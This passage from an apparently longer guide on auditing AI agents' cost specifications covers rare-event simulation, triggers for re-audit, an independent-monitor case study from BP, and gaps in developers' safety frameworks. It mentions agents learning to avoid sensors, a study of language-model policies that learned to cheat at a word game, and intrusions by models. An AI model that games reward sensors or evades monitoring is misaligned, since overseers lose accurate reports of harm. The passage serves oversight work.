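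Rare-event simulation can produce a better estimate with far fewer trials. One method, importance sampling, simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then adjusts the estimate to compensate. Suppose racks collapse only after a forklift bumps them, which happens in 1 shift in 1,000, and a bumped rack collapses 1% of the time under policy A. The auditor simulates 10,000 shifts with a bump in every one and sees about 100 collapses. Dividing that 1% rate by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000, to within about 10%. Without forcing the bumps, the auditor would have to simulate about 10 million shifts to see 100 collapses.

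Another method, splitting, divides the path to disaster into stages. If a rack has to pass through five stages of tilting before it falls, and passes each with probability 1 in 10, the chance of a fall is again 1 in 100,000. The auditor starts 1,000 simulations at each stage, using racks that reached it in the previous batch, and multiplies the five pass rates. This takes 5,000 simulations.

Both methods estimate the collapse rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in the warehouse. If forklifts bump racks five times as often as the auditor assumed, the estimate will be five times too low, and running more simulations won't correct it. Importance sampling can also miss a cause. An auditor who forces a bump in every shift will learn nothing about racks that collapse because of rusted bolts. The list of hazards from the first step determines which causes the simulator includes,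 so the audit may never reveal a hazard missing from that list.

### When to reopen a specification

An audit describes the agent and its setting at one time. The designer should decide beforehand which later changes will trigger another, because it is easy to explain away a bad sign once the agent is earning money. The following signs are good candidates:

- *The recorded cost falls while near misses or held-out harm rise.* The auditor should first rule out a change in how people report near misses.
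- *Minor harm falls but severe harm doesn't.* According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Transocean, the company that owned the Macondo rig, announced its best-ever injury rate for 2009, a year in which four of its employees died in accidents on its rigs. It later disclosed bonuses for its "best ever" year in safety after the year of the blowout.
- *The agent begins to reach situations that were rare or absent under the starting policy.* The correlation measured at the start no longer applies there.
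- *The recorded cost drops suddenly with no loss of reward.* The agent may have learned a better way to work, or a way to avoid the sensor.
- *Someone changes a sensor, a definition, the budget or the place where the agent works.*
- *The agent becomes more capable or gains new permissions.* Old safeguards may then be too weak, which is the hazard that Carlucci and colleagues identified.

Chance alone will produce some false alarms. A rise from 20 near misses in one month to 30 in the next could easily be luck, but a rise from 20 to 40 would be hard to explain that way.

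Logs may help an auditor decide which changes to examine first. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a researcher trained a small language model to play a word game and tried to judge new policies from records of old behaviour. For every policy that had learned to cheat, the records contained too little similar behaviour to support an estimate. This failure was still useful because it showed that the policy was behaving in ways the records didn't cover. A second signal from the logs helped separate harmless changes from cheating. The study used a very small model and one training run per condition, so the method is only a promising way to set priorities.

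### Who should carry out the audit

The person who wrote a cost specification is badly placed to find what it omits, and a team whose bonus depends on releasing the agent has a reason not to look. BP's experience after the Texas City refinery explosion shows the uses and limits of an independent monitor.

The panel that investigated BP's refineries recommended that the company's board engage an independent monitor to report every year for at least five years, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. In May 2007, BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive from another oil company who had been one of the panel's 11 members (BP, 2007). He reported to the chair of the board's safety committee, so he didn't depend on the refinery managers whose work he was judging, and the committee was to publish a report based on his assessment. But he was monitoring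 recommendations he had helped write, so he was less likely than a newcomer to notice anything they had left out.

In his final report in May 2012, Wilson said he had seen continued progress in process safety on each visit to the five refineries, although some work remained. He also judged that BP had suitable systems for continuing the progress. This account comes from BP's own annual report.

Other evidence from the same period is less favourable. OSHA records three fatal accidents at Texas City between June 2007 and October 2008, including one in which the top blew off a pressure vessel. In October 2009 OSHA alleged 709 failures at the refinery and proposed penalties of $87.4 million. Of these failures, 270 concerned repairs and other measures that BP had promised in a 2005 settlement. BP replied that it had completed about 660 required actions on time and that only five were in dispute.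 It later paid $50.6 million for the unfinished work, and OSHA confirmed in July 2012 that BP had corrected those violations.

These findings show that a monitor's reports didn't ensure timely repairs. They don't show that Wilson overlooked the problems, since he may have reported them to the board. His job was to assess and report, while OSHA could inspect the refinery and impose penalties. An auditor of an agent likewise needs the power to delay its release, or must report to someone who has that power and is willing to use it.

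Wilson's remit covered only BP's five US refineries. In the third year of his term, the Macondo well, which BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, blew out. In 2012, BP hired a separate expert to oversee drilling safety. A company could make the same mistake if it audits the warehouse robot but not the forklifts that share its aisles.

The board also needed someone who could question what it was told. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended that BP appoint an independent director with experience in refining and process safety. BP instead hired Wilson and took other steps, and it still had no such director at the time of the blowout. The investigators argued that directors without this background would have depended on company employees to point out gaps in the indicators. The Chemical Safety Board accepted BP's alternative measures in May 2016, according to its *Recommendations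 Status Change Summary*. By then, those measures included several new directors with relevant expertise.

After his term as monitor, Wilson worked with BP's management on process safety worldwide. There is no sign that the prospect of this work influenced his reports, but a company that wants outsiders to trust its auditor would do better to rule out such work in advance.

A warning also has to reach the people who can act on it. Before the 2010 explosion at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, an insurance survey had identified the risk of a methane explosion, but the company's board didn't know the results, and its safety committee had not met for 13 months.

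### What developers publish and what outsiders can check

Mylius observed in 2025 that the leading AI companies had all published safety frameworks, but that none described in detail a structured method for identifying hazards. Such frameworks set out the capability levels at which a company will add safeguards. An outsider can read them and still not know which hazards the company considered and dismissed.

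Carlucci and colleagues examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026, together with other public documents and the relevant laws. They combined these into a description of one typical developer and checked who controls what. The documents gave a fair amount of detail about everyday safeguards, including restricted access, automated monitoring and human review of code. Even for these safeguards, some of the figures were questionable. Monitoring that takes 30 minutes to flag an action may be too slow for an agent that can do a lot in that time.

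The documents were much vaguer about who is in charge. They named nobody as responsible for maintaining access policies, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, or reporting incidents. They named someone who could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. They also didn't identify who writes the rules that the safeguards enforce. Reviewers check changes to the code one at a time, so a series of small changes could weaken protection without any single change looking dangerous.

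Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have filled these gaps internally. Outsiders can't tell whether they have, which is itself a problem where the law already requires the work, as California's does for catastrophic risk assessments.

Outside evaluators sometimes see more than the public, but the developer usually decides how much they see. METR relied on Anthropic's internal report for its review. Even limited outside scrutiny can help, since Anthropic's staff found one of the four intrusions by its models only while gathering material for an outside reviewer.

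BP's shareholders had a similar difficulty before Macondo. The company said in its 2009 annual report that reported major incidents in refining and marketing had fallen by 90% since 2005. The Chemical Safety Board pointed out that readers couldn't tell how many incidents there were, how the company handled near misses or whether the incidents had a common cause. An AI developer that publishes only a falling rate of unsafe behaviour leaves its readers in the same position.

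To repeat the audit in this section, an outside auditor would need the developer's list of hazards, the code that computes the cost, the results of sensor tests and a random sample of full logs. To compare cost and harm over the course of training, the auditor would also need versions of the agent saved before, during and after it. The developer could give an auditor supervised access to these without publishing them. An auditor with access only to the finished agent can look for dangerous behaviour but can't determine whether training caused it.
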